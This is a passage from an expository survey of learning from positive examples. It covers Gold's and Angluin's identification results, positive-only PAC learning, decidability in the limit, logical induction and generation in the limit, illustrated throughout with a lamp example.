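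The important restriction is that P belongs to a countable list of distributions that the learner knows in advance, each valid for one of the candidates. Horning's grammars form such a list. According to Heinz, Angluin's report generalised the result to a broad class of distributions that programs can list and approximate. Under this assumption, even the collection of all sets whose members a program can list is learnable.

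A list is enough because observed frequencies approach true probabilities. Suppose that after m draws the learner names the first distribution on the list whose probabilities all lie within 1/m^(1/4) of the observed frequencies. Chance fluctuations shrink at a rate of about 1/√m, which is faster than this tolerance shrinks, so the true distribution passes the test from some point on. Each earlier distribution differs from the true one by some fixed amount and eventually fails. With probability one, the learner settles on P and therefore on K. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) also uses the convergence of frequencies to identify distributions from a broad class defined by computability.

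*Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (Kapur and Bilardi, 1992) shows that the learner can manage with less. It needs only a procedure that computes, for each candidate and each statement in it, a lower bound on how often that statement would appear if the candidate were the truth. Suppose the learner knows that, if the lamp was lit every day, each draw would have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being day 8. The chance of 20,000 draws without day 8 would then be at most about 1 in 500 million, so the learner can drop "every day". An overgeneral candidate always contains some false statement, which never appears, so with such a bound its absence eventually counts against the candidate. This indirect negative evidence fails when an adversary chooses the text, but it works here because the learner knows how long a true statement can plausibly go without appearing.

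Without such knowledge, the limit applies again. Angluin proved, in the version Kalavasis and colleagues restate, that if a countable collection lacks tell-tales, then for every learner there is a valid distribution under which, with probability at least 1/3, it fails to identify K.

In the lamp example, a distribution can mislead a learner as an adversary would. Suppose a learner identifies every finite world under every valid distribution. Start with a distribution that always yields day 1. After some number of draws, t₁, the learner names world 1 with probability at least 90%. Now give day 2 a probability so small that it would rarely appear in t₁ draws. This new distribution is valid for world 2, so at some later time t₂ the learner names world 2 with probability at least 90%. Add day 3 with a far smaller probability, and continue forever. The resulting distribution gives every day a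 positive probability, so the correct answer is "every day". But at each of the times t₁, t₂, t₃, ..., the draws almost certainly look as they would in a finite world, and the learner names that finite world with probability close to 90%.

Heinz quotes Angluin's conclusion that in this case "stochastic input gives no greater power than the ability to flip coins". A lamp learner that flips a coin once to choose between the cautious and the bold policy, and then follows that policy forever, succeeds with probability 1/2 in every world. But if the learner must succeed with probability above 2/3, coin flips don't make any more collections identifiable.

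Kalavasis and colleagues show that for collections with tell-tales, the chance of a wrong guess can fall almost exponentially in the number of draws n, at a rate e^(−g(n)) for any chosen function g that grows more slowly than n. Their learner splits the sample into batches, runs an ordinary identification algorithm on each, and takes a vote. Once the batches are long enough for each vote to be right with probability 6/7, the chance of a wrong overall result falls exponentially in the number of batches. The required length isn't known in advance, so the learner lets the batches grow slowly, which makes the rate fall just short of exponential. If a collection lacks tell-tales, then for every learner there is some valid distribution on which the chance of error doesn't fall to zero, so no rate is possible.

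These results apply to children and other real learners only if their evidence resembles draws from a fixed distribution that appears on a known list. Heinz doubts that it does, because what people say depends on countless circumstances outside language. Horning notes that the draws needn't be strictly independent as long as the relative frequencies converge, which weakens this objection. The learners that succeed in principle are also impractically slow, because they work through a list of every grammar or distribution.

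### A fixed number of examples

Even an exponential rate doesn't determine how many examples are enough, because the constants depend on the distribution. Positive-only PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning requires a single number that works for all distributions. This is the approximation task described earlier. The learner sees draws only from the true part of a distribution D, but its error on all of D must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. D may give some truths zero probability, in which case even infinitely many draws would not form a text.

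One simple learner outputs the closure of its sample, the set of statements that belong to every candidate consistent with the examples. K is one of those candidates, so the closure contains no falsehoods, and its only possible errors are omitted truths.

For the lamp, if the latest day in the sample is m, the closure is world m. This is the cautious learner again, and now it succeeds in every world, including the one where the lamp never goes out. Let d be the latest day such that day d and the later lit days together make up at least 5% of the draws. If at least one draw falls on day d or later, the closure misses only days after d, which make up less than 5%. The chance that n draws all fall before day d is at most 0.95ⁿ, and

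0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05 when n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

So 59 examples are enough for an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, whatever D and K are. If the lamp never goes out, the learner still doesn't discover this. It guesses a finite world that is wrong about infinitely many days, but those days have so little total probability that they hardly affect its score.

Ben-David and colleagues credit Geréb-Graus with finding, in 1989, which collections allow this kind of learning. The answer uses the VC dimension of a collection, which is the size of the largest set of statements from which its members can pick out every subset. The lamp worlds have VC dimension 1 because a world can include or exclude any one day after the first, but can't include the later of two days without the earlier. With labelled examples, a collection is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. With positive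 examples only, the collection of all finite intersections of candidates must also have finite VC dimension.

The VC dimension of the intersections of candidates is the size of the largest set of statements such that, for each statement, some candidate lacks it and contains all the others. The days 6, 10 and 15 form such a set if the lamp may have been lit on every i-th day for any i. The multiples of 2 include 6 and 10 but not 15, the multiples of 3 include 6 and 15 but not 10, and the multiples of 5 include 10 and 15 but not 6. By intersecting such candidates we can remove any combination of the statements, and so pick out every subset. Conversely, if intersections pick out every subset, then for each statement some intersection removes only that one, and it must involve a candidate that lacks that statement and contains the others.

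Suppose no pattern has more than d statements. Then the closure learner succeeds, by the following argument. Take n + 1 positive draws, and choose as few of them as possible with the same closure as the whole sample. None of the chosen draws lies in the closure of the other chosen ones, since otherwise we could drop it. So for each of them some candidate lacks it and contains the rest. The chosen draws therefore form the pattern, and there are at most d of them. Every other draw lies in the closure of the remaining n. Since the draws are interchangeable, the last one has a chance of at most

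d/(n + 1)

of falling outside the closure of the first n. This chance is the average share of the true draws that the closure misses, so n can be large enough to make a miss above ε as unlikely as desired. For the lamp d is 1, because the latest day alone determines the closure.

### When everything is true except one statement

If the pattern occurs at every size, no learner succeeds. The simplest example is the collection in which exactly one statement is false and the rest are true. Suppose that one of a million such statements, chosen at random, is false and has half the probability under D. The other half is spread evenly over the 999,999 true statements. The learner sees 1,000 true examples and must reach an error of 5%.

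The learner's answer must exclude the false statement, since including it adds 50% to the error. The learner doesn't know which statement is false, but it can improve its chances by excluding many. With an allowed error of 5%, it can exclude about a tenth of the truths, or 100,000 statements. At least 999,000 statements haven't appeared in the sample, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The learner's chance of excluding it is therefore about 10%, far below a target such as 95%. For any fixed number of examples, a large enough set of statements gives the same result.

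But this collection is easy to identify in the limit. The learner always guesses that the first statement not yet seen is the false one. If statement 40 is false, statements 1 to 39 all eventually appear in the text, and from then on the guess is right. The collection has tell-tales because no candidate lies inside another. (The version that also allows for no false statement at all is the one that can't be identified.)

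So neither identification nor approximation guarantees the other. The lamp worlds are easy to approximate but impossible to identify, and the reverse is true of the collection with one false statement. A learner in the limit can wait until all the truths that matter have appeared, however rare they are, but it must then get every statement right. A PAC learner can ignore rare statements, but it must answer after a fixed number of examples, when nearly all the truths may be missing from the sample, just as the falsehood is.

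Labels would remove the difficulty in this example, since the collection has VC dimension 1. A learner with labelled draws can answer "everything is true" until it meets the false statement. If that statement has a probability of at least 5%, 59 draws will include it with a probability of at least 95%. If it has a lower probability, the answer is already good enough. Some other collections that are identifiable in the limit are too rich for PAC learning even with labels, such as the candidates "lit on every i-th day". For any one of the days 6, 10 and 15, some candidate leaves out that day and contains the other two. Sets of days with this property exist at every size, and the intersection of two candidates is again a candidate, so the candidates can pick out every subset of such a set. Heinz mentions another example, the collection of all finite sets.

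Assuming that truths are common doesn't help. In the example they make up half of D, and *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) reports that the condition on intersections stays the same even when the true part must have substantial probability. But an assumption about how D spreads its probability can help. If no single statement could have more than 5% of the probability, "everything is true" would be an acceptable answer in the example. Ben-David and colleagues report that under a mild smoothness condition on D, all collections with finite VC dimension become learnable from positive examples.

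*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) points out that Valiant's original 1984 model differed from what people now call PAC learning. In Valiant's model, the learner saw only positive examples and its answer could contain no falsehoods, but it could ask whether any statement of its choice was true. Without these questions, the condition on intersections applies again. Allowing a few falsehoods therefore doesn't make more collections learnable, which is less surprising given that the closure learner never includes any.

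Hanneke and colleagues prove that letting a learner ask whether particular statements are true makes some further collections learnable. But the questions don't help if at most one statement is false. A learner that has asked about a thousand statements, and been told that each is true, still can't rule out that some other statement is false. It can safely output only the statements it has seen or asked about, which may be a negligible part of the truth.

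Positive examples can be supplemented with unlabelled ones, which are easier to obtain and are drawn from D with truths and falsehoods mixed together. Learning from both is called positive-and-unlabelled learning. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of medical records, which list confirmed cases of a disease while the remaining patients may or may not have it. In the example with a million statements, the false one makes up half of the unlabelled draws and none of the positive ones. A truth that common would make up at least half of the positive draws, so a few dozen draws of each kind are enough to identify the falsehood. This inference requires the positive examples to be a fair sample of the truths. If doctors never confirmed mild cases, mild cases would look like healthy patients. Mansouri and Ben-David have also proved lower bounds on how many unlabelled examples a learner needs.

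### Answers that must be candidates

The closure of a sample need not be one of the candidates. A learner that must always answer with a candidate is called proper. With labelled data, this requirement doesn't change which collections are learnable, but with positive examples it can matter even when there are only two candidates. Suppose the candidates are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. A sample of only 1s has the closure {1}, which is a safe answer but not a candidate. If the truth is {1, 2}, D may put half its probability on 1 and half on 3, and if the truth is {1, 3}, half on 1 and half on 2. The learner sees only 1s in both cases, so whichever candidate it picks, its error is one half in one of them.

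Oddly, adding candidates can help. Let the truths be {1, i}, where i may be any number from 2 upwards. If the sample contains only 1s, the learner can pick a number M at random from a long range of N numbers and answer {1, M}. Any particular falsehood has at most a 1/N chance of being in the answer, so the average error from falsehoods is at most 1/N, whatever D is. If i is at all common, it will have appeared in the sample.

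The learner needs the coin flips here because a deterministic learner that sees a thousand 1s always adds the same number, say 5. Its error is one half if the truth is {1, 6} and D is split evenly between 1 and 5.

Ben-David and colleagues give an exact condition for spreading the risk in this way. For every η > 0 there must be a number M such that, for every sample that fits some candidate, one can list M candidates that contain the sample. No statement outside the sample's closure may belong to more than a fraction η of the listed candidates. A randomised proper learner exists exactly when this condition holds and the collection has finite VC dimension. If the condition holds, the learner picks a candidate from the list at random. Something like this condition is necessary because, for any statement x outside the closure of a sample, some candidate contains the sample but not x. If that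 candidate is the truth, D may put half its probability on x. The learner gets the same evidence whichever x this is, so each such x must rarely appear in its random answer.

This result refutes a conjecture that Natarajan made in 1987, when he began the study of proper learning from positive examples. He had shown that if the answer may contain no falsehoods, a proper learner needs a collection in which intersections of candidates are also candidates, and he expected the same when some falsehoods are allowed. The counterexample from Ben-David and colleagues consists of the candidates {1}, {2} and {1, 2, i} for every i from 3 upwards. When a sample contains both 1s and 2s, its closure {1, 2} isn't a candidate. Even a deterministic learner can then succeed by counting the 1s in the sample and adding the statement with that number to {1, 2}. The count varies by chance from one sample to the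 next, so the sample supplies the randomness. A sample that contains only 1s has no such variation, so this method fails for the candidates {1, i}.

*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) constructs a collection for which the standard axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC, can neither prove nor disprove that a deterministic proper learner exists, provided that the axioms are consistent. The collection has VC dimension 2, and a randomised learner provably succeeds on it.

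The construction uses an infinite set A and a numbered list of extra statements called markers. The candidates are all the single statements and all the sets made of A plus one marker. If the sample contains two or more different members of A, its closure is A, which isn't a candidate. The learner can then name a single statement and miss nearly everything else, or name A with a marker that may be false. To be safe, it must vary the marker from sample to sample. But if A is large enough, a theorem of Erdős and Rado shows that for each sample size, A has an infinite subset on which the learner makes the same choice for every sample without repeats. If that choice is always the same marker, D can put much of its probability on that marker while a different one is true.

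"Large enough" here means larger than any set obtained from the real numbers by taking the set of all subsets finitely many times. For smaller sets A, the learner can sometimes vary its choice well enough. ZFC leaves open how certain infinite sizes compare, and for a set A of one such size, whether the learner can do this depends on which further axioms we adopt. So no measure like the VC dimension, where finitely many statements and candidates are enough to prove any lower bound, can determine in general which collections have deterministic proper learners.

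This problem does not arise for sets of sentences. Finite strings over a finite alphabet can be put in a numbered list, and for every domain that can be listed this way, it is provable in ZFC that three conditions together are necessary and sufficient for a deterministic proper learner: finite VC dimension, the condition on spreading risk, and the requirement that the closure of each statement that can be true is itself a candidate.

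## Statements that can be negated, and truths that no proof system lists

So far, the lamp example has included no statements that the lamp was off on a given day. That restriction suits grammar, because a string can be ungrammatical without any grammatical sentence having to appear in people's speech as a result. ("That string is ungrammatical" is a grammatical sentence whether or not it is true.) Truth is different because if "the lamp was lit on day 8" is false, then "the lamp was off on day 8" is true, and a text that presents every truth must eventually present it.

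### Negations in place of labels

Suppose the domain contains both "the lamp was lit on day n" and "the lamp was off on day n" for every day n. The truths of world 7 are now that the lamp was lit on days 1 to 7 and off on every later day. The learner can now identify every world as it would with an informant, because "off on day 8" gives the same information as the label "false" on "lit on day 8". It guesses "every day" until an "off" statement appears, and from then on it names the world numbered by the latest day reported as lit.

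As in the lamp example, no candidate can be strictly contained in another if every candidate contains exactly one of each statement and its negation. If K were strictly contained in L, some statement s would belong to L but not to K. The negation of s would then belong to K, and therefore to L, so L would contain both s and its negation, contradicting the assumption.

A wrong candidate therefore always lacks some truth, so overgeneralisation is impossible. Angluin's condition holds trivially, because the empty set is a tell-tale for every candidate. Her learner then names the first candidate on the list that contains everything seen so far. It drops each wrong candidate before K for good once a truth missing from that candidate appears. So any collection whose members fit on a numbered list is identifiable, including those that Gold's theorem rules out when negations are missing.

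In the lamp example, it would be enough to add the statement "day n was the last day the lamp was lit" for each n, without adding full negation. World 7 then contains a truth that the infinite world lacks, so its truths are no longer a subset of the infinite world's.

All this depends on the text presenting the negative truths too. Suppose the source is a caretaker who records every day the lamp was lit but mentions the other days only when so inclined. If the caretaker may never mention them, the record for world 7 can consist of the same seven statements as before, and the adversary of Gold's theorem wins again. The learner needs surprisingly little, though. If the caretaker reports at least one "off" day whenever there is one, the learner described above still succeeds. (For language models there is also the separate, empirical question of whether they learn from the negated sentences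 they see.)

### Theorems are not all the truths

A source may be unable to state every truth, even if none is deliberately withheld. The standard example is arithmetic, whose sentences are claims about the whole numbers, built from addition, multiplication, connectives such as "not" and "and", and the phrases "for every number" and "there is a number". Each sentence is either true or false, so the set of arithmetical truths contains either the sentence or its negation, but not both. If a source presented all the truths, a learner could find out whether any sentence is true by waiting for it or its negation to appear.

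No program can list exactly the truths of arithmetic. We can encode the steps of a computation as numbers, so for each program k there is an arithmetical sentence that is true exactly when k halts. If some program listed exactly the truths, we could watch its output until either that sentence or its negation appeared. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

The argument applies to any system of mathematical proof whose proofs a program can check. A program can list the theorems of such a system by going through all possible proofs. If all the theorems are true, the list must leave out some true statement. It also leaves out the negation of that statement, which is false, so the system leaves the statement undecided. This is a version of the incompleteness theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A text made of the system's theorems therefore never contains the statement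 or its negation.

Some of the missing truths have the form "program k never halts". If a system proved every true sentence of this form, we could find out whether any program halts by running it while searching for a proof that it never does. No algorithm can do this for every program, so there is some program k that runs forever without the system having a proof of it. The theorems still include "program k is running after 1 step", "program k is running after 2 steps" and so on, because running the program proves each of them. Similarly, a text about a lamp could include that it was lit on day 1, day 2 and every later day, but never that it will stay lit.

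Identification as defined so far doesn't help with this problem. There is only one set of arithmetical truths, so a learner can name it before seeing any data. But no program can check whether a given statement belongs to this set, as the learners in the earlier examples could for their candidates. The useful question is whether a program can classify arithmetical sentences as true or false if, like Gold's learners, it may revise its answers.

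### Deciding in the limit

To judge the statement "program k never halts", a program can answer "true", run program k, and switch to "false" if program k halts. It changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is always correct, even where no proof exists.

Putnam (1965), in *Trial and error predicates and the solution to a problem of Mostowski*, asked what becomes decidable if a decision procedure may change its answer finitely often. Gold published a paper on the same idea that year. A program decides a set A in the limit if, for every s, it gives an endless series of answers about whether s belongs to A, and all the answers from some point on are correct.

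We can describe these sets exactly by counting quantifiers, the phrases "there is" and "for every". If a program decides A in the limit, then s belongs to A exactly when

there is a time t such that, for every n ≥ t, answer n is "yes".

Because the answers settle, this is equivalent to a condition with the quantifiers the other way round:

for every time t, there is an n ≥ t such that answer n is "yes".

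So membership in A can be defined both in the form "there is an x such that for every y" and in the form "for every x there is a y", where in each case a program can check the condition after the quantifiers.

Conversely, any set with both kinds of definition is decidable in the limit. Negating the second definition shows that non-membership also has the form "there is an x such that for every y". Exactly one of the two claims, "s belongs" and "s doesn't belong", is true. The program puts the possible values of x for both claims in a single list and tests each against more and more values of y. At each step, it outputs the claim that goes with the first x in the list that hasn't failed. Every x for the false claim eventually fails, while some x for the true claim never does, so the output eventually settles on the true claim.

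Arithmetical truth isn't decidable in the limit. Suppose a program decided it in the limit. The program's answers come from a computation, so arithmetic can express that they settle on "true" for a given sentence. Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences then gives a sentence λ that is true exactly when the program's answers about λ do not settle on "true". If the answers settle on "true", λ is false, and if they settle on "false", λ is true, so the program is wrong about λ in both cases.

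A text of theorems can't get the program past this barrier, because the program could have generated the theorems itself. More limits would help. No program decides in the limit whether program k halts on every input, but two nested limits are enough. For any numbers m and n, a program can check whether program k halts on each of the first m inputs within n steps. As n grows with m fixed, the result settles on whether program k halts on the first m inputs. As m then grows, these final results settle on whether it halts on every input. A learner with a single series of guesses can't do this, because it has no general way to determine when the inner result is final.

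*Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy* (Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur, 1975) proves that every function definable in arithmetic comes from a very simple computable function by applying Gold's limit operation finitely many times. Sentences with more alternating quantifiers need more limits, and sentences can have any number of alternations, so no fixed number of limits covers all of arithmetic.

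### Learning a theory from particular facts

Outside mathematics, too, the data are mostly particular facts, while the claims of interest are general. Several researchers in the 1980s adapted Gold's framework to this situation. Their learner receives both positive and negative particular facts, so it has the negative evidence that Gold's text lacks.

Ehud Shapiro's *Inductive Inference of Theories from Facts* (1981) describes a system that proposes a finite set of rules and repairs it. Suppose its rules are "the lamp was lit on day 1" and "if the lamp was lit on one day, it was lit on the next". Together they imply that the lamp was lit on day 8. If a fact labelled false shows that it wasn't, at least one rule must be wrong, and the system traces the derivation backwards to find it. It first checks whether the lamp was lit on day 7. If it was, the second rule has derived a falsehood from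 a truth, and the system discards it. When the remaining rules imply too little, the system adds more specific versions of the discarded ones, such as a rule that applies only before day 7. The system finds a correct set in the limit, provided that some finite set of rules yields the true facts by derivations of limited length. It needs a fact labelled false before it can discard a rule, so from positive facts alone it would never detect that its rules implied too much.

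Daniel Osherson and Scott Weinstein studied a narrower task in *Paradigms of Truth Detection* (1989), where the learner only has to determine whether one given sentence is true of the objects it is observing. Even signed facts may be too little for this. Suppose infinitely many objects stand in a line, and the text eventually settles, for any two of them, which one is further left. Is there a leftmost object? An adversary keeps adding objects on the right until the learner answers "yes", then adds one on the far left, and repeats. If the learner at some point never answers "yes" again, the line has a leftmost object and the learner is wrong. If it answers "yes" infinitely often, the line has no leftmost object and the learner never settles on "no". (The earlier result about negations doesn't apply, because the possible arrangements of infinitely many objects don't fit on a numbered list.)

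In *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth* (1989), Kelly and Glymour distinguished two standards of success. The stricter standard requires the learner's theory to be the complete truth from some time on. The weaker one requires the learner to eventually judge each sentence correctly and never change that judgment, though it may never have settled all of them at once. Suppose the lamp may be lit on any set of days. With signed reports, the learner settles each day's statement as soon as its report arrives, but it can't always name the whole pattern, because there are more patterns than finite descriptions. Kelly and Glymour worked out which standard is achievable for logical languages of different richness, both for computable learners and for unlimited ones.

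### Logical induction

The sentence-by-sentence standard also suits a learner that reads theorems. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) construct a program that receives a growing list of theorems and assigns probabilities to sentences. In their main example, the theorems come from Peano arithmetic, a standard axiom system for the whole numbers, and the list on day n contains every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. Each day the program outputs a finite table of sentences and their probabilities, and any sentence not in the table has probability 0.

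Garrabrant and colleagues define what makes the probabilities reasonable by treating them as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 70% means that anyone can buy or sell a share for 70 cents. A trader has a strategy for each day that determines what to buy and sell at the given prices. The strategy for day n must be computable in time at most polynomial in n, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices.

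On any day, the theorems proved so far allow certain assignments of truth and falsehood to the sentences, and each assignment gives the trader's holdings a value. The trader exploits the market if those values never fall below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day risks only the purchases it makes before the theorem appears, then gains 50 cents a day. A logical inductor is a computable series of prices that no such trader can exploit.

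Such a series exists, and the construction is explicit. A program lists all the traders, gives each of them budgets that cap its losses, and combines them with shrinking weights into one large trader. If any individual trader could exploit the market, the large one could too. On day n, the program searches for prices at which the large trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Its total gains then stay below

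1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar,

so it doesn't exploit the market, and neither does anyone else. Suitable prices always exist because the orders are continuous. Between a price at which the trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither.

Many properties follow if no trader can exploit the market. The price of every sentence converges, because if a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are also coherent as probabilities. Theorems get probability 1, sentences that the axioms refute get 0, and if two sentences exclude each other, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities.

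Coherence about theorems is easy to achieve, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. A program could give every sentence probability 0 until a proof appeared and then switch to 1. The more interesting results concern sentences whose proofs are still far off. Imagine a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. For each n, the claim that its output on input n is 0, 1 or 2 is a theorem that is easy to write down, but proving it may require running the program for an immense time. For any sequence of theorems that is easy to write down, the probability that a logical inductor gives to the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are. If that probability were below 1 − ε infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect the profit.

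Where there is no such pattern, the inductor uses frequencies. For example, claims that certain digits extremely far into the decimal expansion of π are 7 are all decidable. If no efficient method can predict these digits, a logical inductor learns to give each claim a probability of about 10% until it can work out the answer.

In both examples, either the sentence or its negation eventually appears among the theorems. For such sentences the list of theorems is a slow informant, and a logical inductor extrapolates from the part it has seen. An undecidable sentence never gets this feedback, and its limiting probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. To see why it can't be 0, consider a trader with $1 who buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. If the price fell to 0, the trader would buy infinitely many shares for at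 most $1 in total. The theorems never rule out that the sentence is true, so the possible value of these shares would grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a lower bound,

P(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ)),

for the limiting probability of any sentence φ that the axioms don't refute. Here κ(φ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs φ, and C is a positive constant. Simple undecidable sentences thus stay further from 0.

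The consistency of Peano arithmetic is a good example, since Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor becomes nearly certain by day n, as n grows, that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols. But its probability for "no proof of a contradiction exists" converges to a value below 1. In the lamp example, the inductor comes to expect the lamp to be lit on any day anyone can name, but never becomes certain that the lamp will stay lit forever.

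A logical inductor does worse on such sentences than the simple program that answers "true" until it finds a contradiction, because that program settles on the right answer. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that if every instance of a general statement holds, a good reasoner's belief in the statement should approach certainty as it sees more instances. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit.

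We can see why by applying Gaifman's demand to all general statements, including those whose instances contain quantifiers. Sentences without quantifiers are provable or refutable, so their limiting probabilities are correct. If every instance of a general statement is true and has probability 1, Gaifman's demand gives the statement probability 1. If some instance is false and has probability 0, coherence gives the statement probability 0. Repeating this argument one quantifier at a time, we find that the limiting probability is 1 for every arithmetical truth and 0 for every falsehood. A program could then decide arithmetical truth in the limit by answering "true" whenever the current probability is above one half, but no program can decide arithmetical truth in the limit. The simple program avoids this problem only because it handles one kind of sentence and does not assign coherent probabilities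 to the rest.

Self-reference prevented the program from deciding arithmetical truth, but it is less of a problem for probabilities. For each day n, there is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on that day is below 80 cents. As n grows, the day-n prices of these sentences converge to 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell on which side of 80 cents each price will fall.

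These guarantees share a weakness with identification in the limit, because they restrict what happens eventually and hardly anything before that. If someone set all of a logical inductor's probabilities to 0 on day 23 and left the other days alone, it would still be a logical inductor. Nor can any program calculate how long to wait for a theorem's probability to come within a given distance of 1. If one could, we could determine whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking the sentence's probability against these deadlines. The probability of an unprovable sentence ends up below 1 by some fixed amount, so it would eventually miss a deadline. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore present the algorithm as a theoretical ideal and not as a practical tool.

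### Do theorems have usable regularities?

In *Can we apply formal theory analysis to the truth of LLM outputs?*, a post that also appeared on LessWrong, Sergia suggests that language models may be unable to learn truth at all. Sergia imagines a machine that prints the true statements of a simple formal system one by one. The learner uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised and uncomputable method that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Given the beginning of a true statement, the learner must continue it so that the whole statement is true.

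Sergia expects, by intuition rather than proof, that the share of true formulas printed so far that begin with a given symbol will go up and down forever without approaching a limit. If so, more data would not help this learner, which would memorise the truths it had seen without generalising to new ones. Models would then need feedback from real tasks, such as whether a patient recovered.

The share of theorems that begin with "not" depends on the order in which they are listed. Suppose infinitely many theorems begin with "not" and infinitely many don't. If a machine prints the two kinds alternately, the share of "not" approaches one half. If another machine prints the same theorems in alternating runs of each kind, with each run twice as long as the last, the share never settles.

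The conclusion about memorising also fails in Sergia's own set-up. In the long run, Solomonoff induction predicts as well as any computable predictor, apart from a bounded total error. The printing machine is a program, so a copy of it predicts the list perfectly. A learner that uses Solomonoff induction therefore has a bounded total error on the list and eventually predicts new theorems almost perfectly. Logical induction shows that a computable learner can also pick up patterns among theorems before they are proved. Sergia's worry does apply to some truths, such as the late digits of π, where a limited learner may do no better than giving each possible digit a one-in-ten chance.

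Commenters on LessWrong mostly questioned how relevant theorems are to language models. One argued that people care more about historical and practical facts, which they come to know in a different way from theorems. The same commenter saw no reason why human mathematicians should be inherently better than language models at spotting possible truths, since both rely on heuristics. Another agreed that learning from positive examples alone is probably very inefficient, but said that supervised fine-tuning also lets models learn from their mistakes.

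The most precise reply distinguished writing true sentences from judging whether a sentence is true. A program can easily ensure that every beginning it writes extends to a provable sentence, by picking a theorem at random from the list and writing it out from the first symbol. But no program can determine in general whether a beginning it is given extends to a provable sentence.

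## Producing new true statements without identifying the truth

A program can print theorems of arithmetic forever without being able to determine which arithmetical sentences are true. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that learning from examples has a similar gap between producing truths and identifying them. Their theorem covers every countable collection of infinite candidates, where countable means that the candidates can be put on a numbered list. For each such collection, some algorithm generates in the limit, meaning that it eventually outputs only new truths, whichever candidate is K and whatever the order of the text.

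This doesn't contradict Gold's theorem, because the generator never has to name K. For example, no learner can identify the collection for the lamp that was lit every day except at most one, but a generator can always output the day after the latest day seen. If the lamp was off on day 40, then once a later day appears in the text, all further outputs are later than day 40 and therefore true. The adversary in the identification proof waits for a guess about which day is missing, and this generator never makes one.

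The two tasks also differ in which errors matter. A guess that contains only part of K fails to identify K, but every statement in it is true. A generator can therefore work safely from a subset of K, and only has to avoid sets that contain false statements.

### Simple methods and where they fail

The safest method is to output members of the closure, which are sure to be true. It works for Kleinberg and Mullainathan's collection of arithmetic progressions, which no learner can identify. If the examples include 10 and 16, then K must also contain 22, 28, 34 and so on, because the step of the progression must divide 6.

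But the closure may contain nothing new. If the lamp was off on at most one day, any day not yet seen could be that day, so the closure is just the sample. The generator then has to output statements that might be false, but it must eventually stop outputting false ones.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan give another example, in which K is a progression plus any finite set of extra numbers. Their generator takes the two largest numbers seen so far and continues with the same gap. Suppose K consists of the multiples of 5 and the number 1,001. After 10 and 1,001, the generator outputs 1,992, which is false. Once two multiples of 5 above 1,001 have appeared in the text, such as 1,005 and 1,020, it outputs 1,035, and all its later outputs are true. This method works only for progressions, though, while the theorem covers every countable collection.

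One approach is for the generator to go through the list in order, using each candidate until an example contradicts it. If a candidate before K properly contains K, the generator gets stuck, which is the same overgeneralisation problem as before. For example, if the first candidate is the set of all positive integers and K is the set of even numbers, a generator that outputs the smallest unseen member will output 1 forever. The method must fail in some cases, since otherwise it would also identify K.

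Another idea is to use the smallest candidate that fits the examples, but there may not be one. Suppose the lamp was lit on every even day and, starting from some unknown day, on every odd day too. If the examples so far are all even days, then for any starting day, a later one gives a smaller candidate that still fits.

### Critical candidates

Kleinberg and Mullainathan solve this by comparing each candidate only with those before it on the list. Number the candidates L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, and call a candidate consistent if it contains all the examples so far. A consistent candidate Lₙ is critical if

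Lₙ ⊆ Lᵢ for every consistent Lᵢ with i < n.

The first consistent candidate is always critical, because no consistent candidate comes before it. Each critical candidate is, by definition, a subset of every critical candidate earlier in the list, so the critical candidates form a nested chain.

K eventually joins this chain and stays in it. Only finitely many candidates come before K. If one of them lacks some member of K, that member eventually appears in the text, and the candidate is inconsistent from then on. Once this has happened to all such candidates, every consistent candidate before K contains K, so K is critical.

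At step t, the generator considers the first t candidates, takes the last critical one, and outputs the first member of that candidate that hasn't appeared in the text. Let z be K's position on the list. Once t is at least z and K is permanently critical, the last critical candidate is either K or a later member of the chain. Either way, it lies inside K, so the output is true. Since every candidate is infinite, there is always an unseen member to output.

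Angluin's learner needs tell-tales to avoid earlier candidates that strictly contain K. The generator can ignore those because it always uses the last candidate in the chain.

### A worked run

Suppose the three candidates are, in order, the set of positive integers, the set of even numbers and the set of multiples of 4. K is the set of even numbers, and the text begins 4, 8, 12, 6.

| New example | Critical candidates considered | Output |
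|---|---|---|
| 4 | positive integers | 1 |
| 8 | positive integers, even numbers | 2 |
| 12 | positive integers, even numbers, multiples of 4 | 16 |
| 6 | positive integers, even numbers | 2 |

At the first step the generator considers only the first candidate, and its output, 1, is false. The second output is true. At the third step all the examples are multiples of 4, so the generator outputs only multiples of 4 and produces 16. This output is true, but the restriction is overcautious, since 2 is also true and comes earlier. The example 6 then rules out the multiples of 4, and the generator returns to the even numbers. It outputs 2 again, which the rule allows because 2 hasn't appeared in the text. A small change to the rule prevents this repetition.

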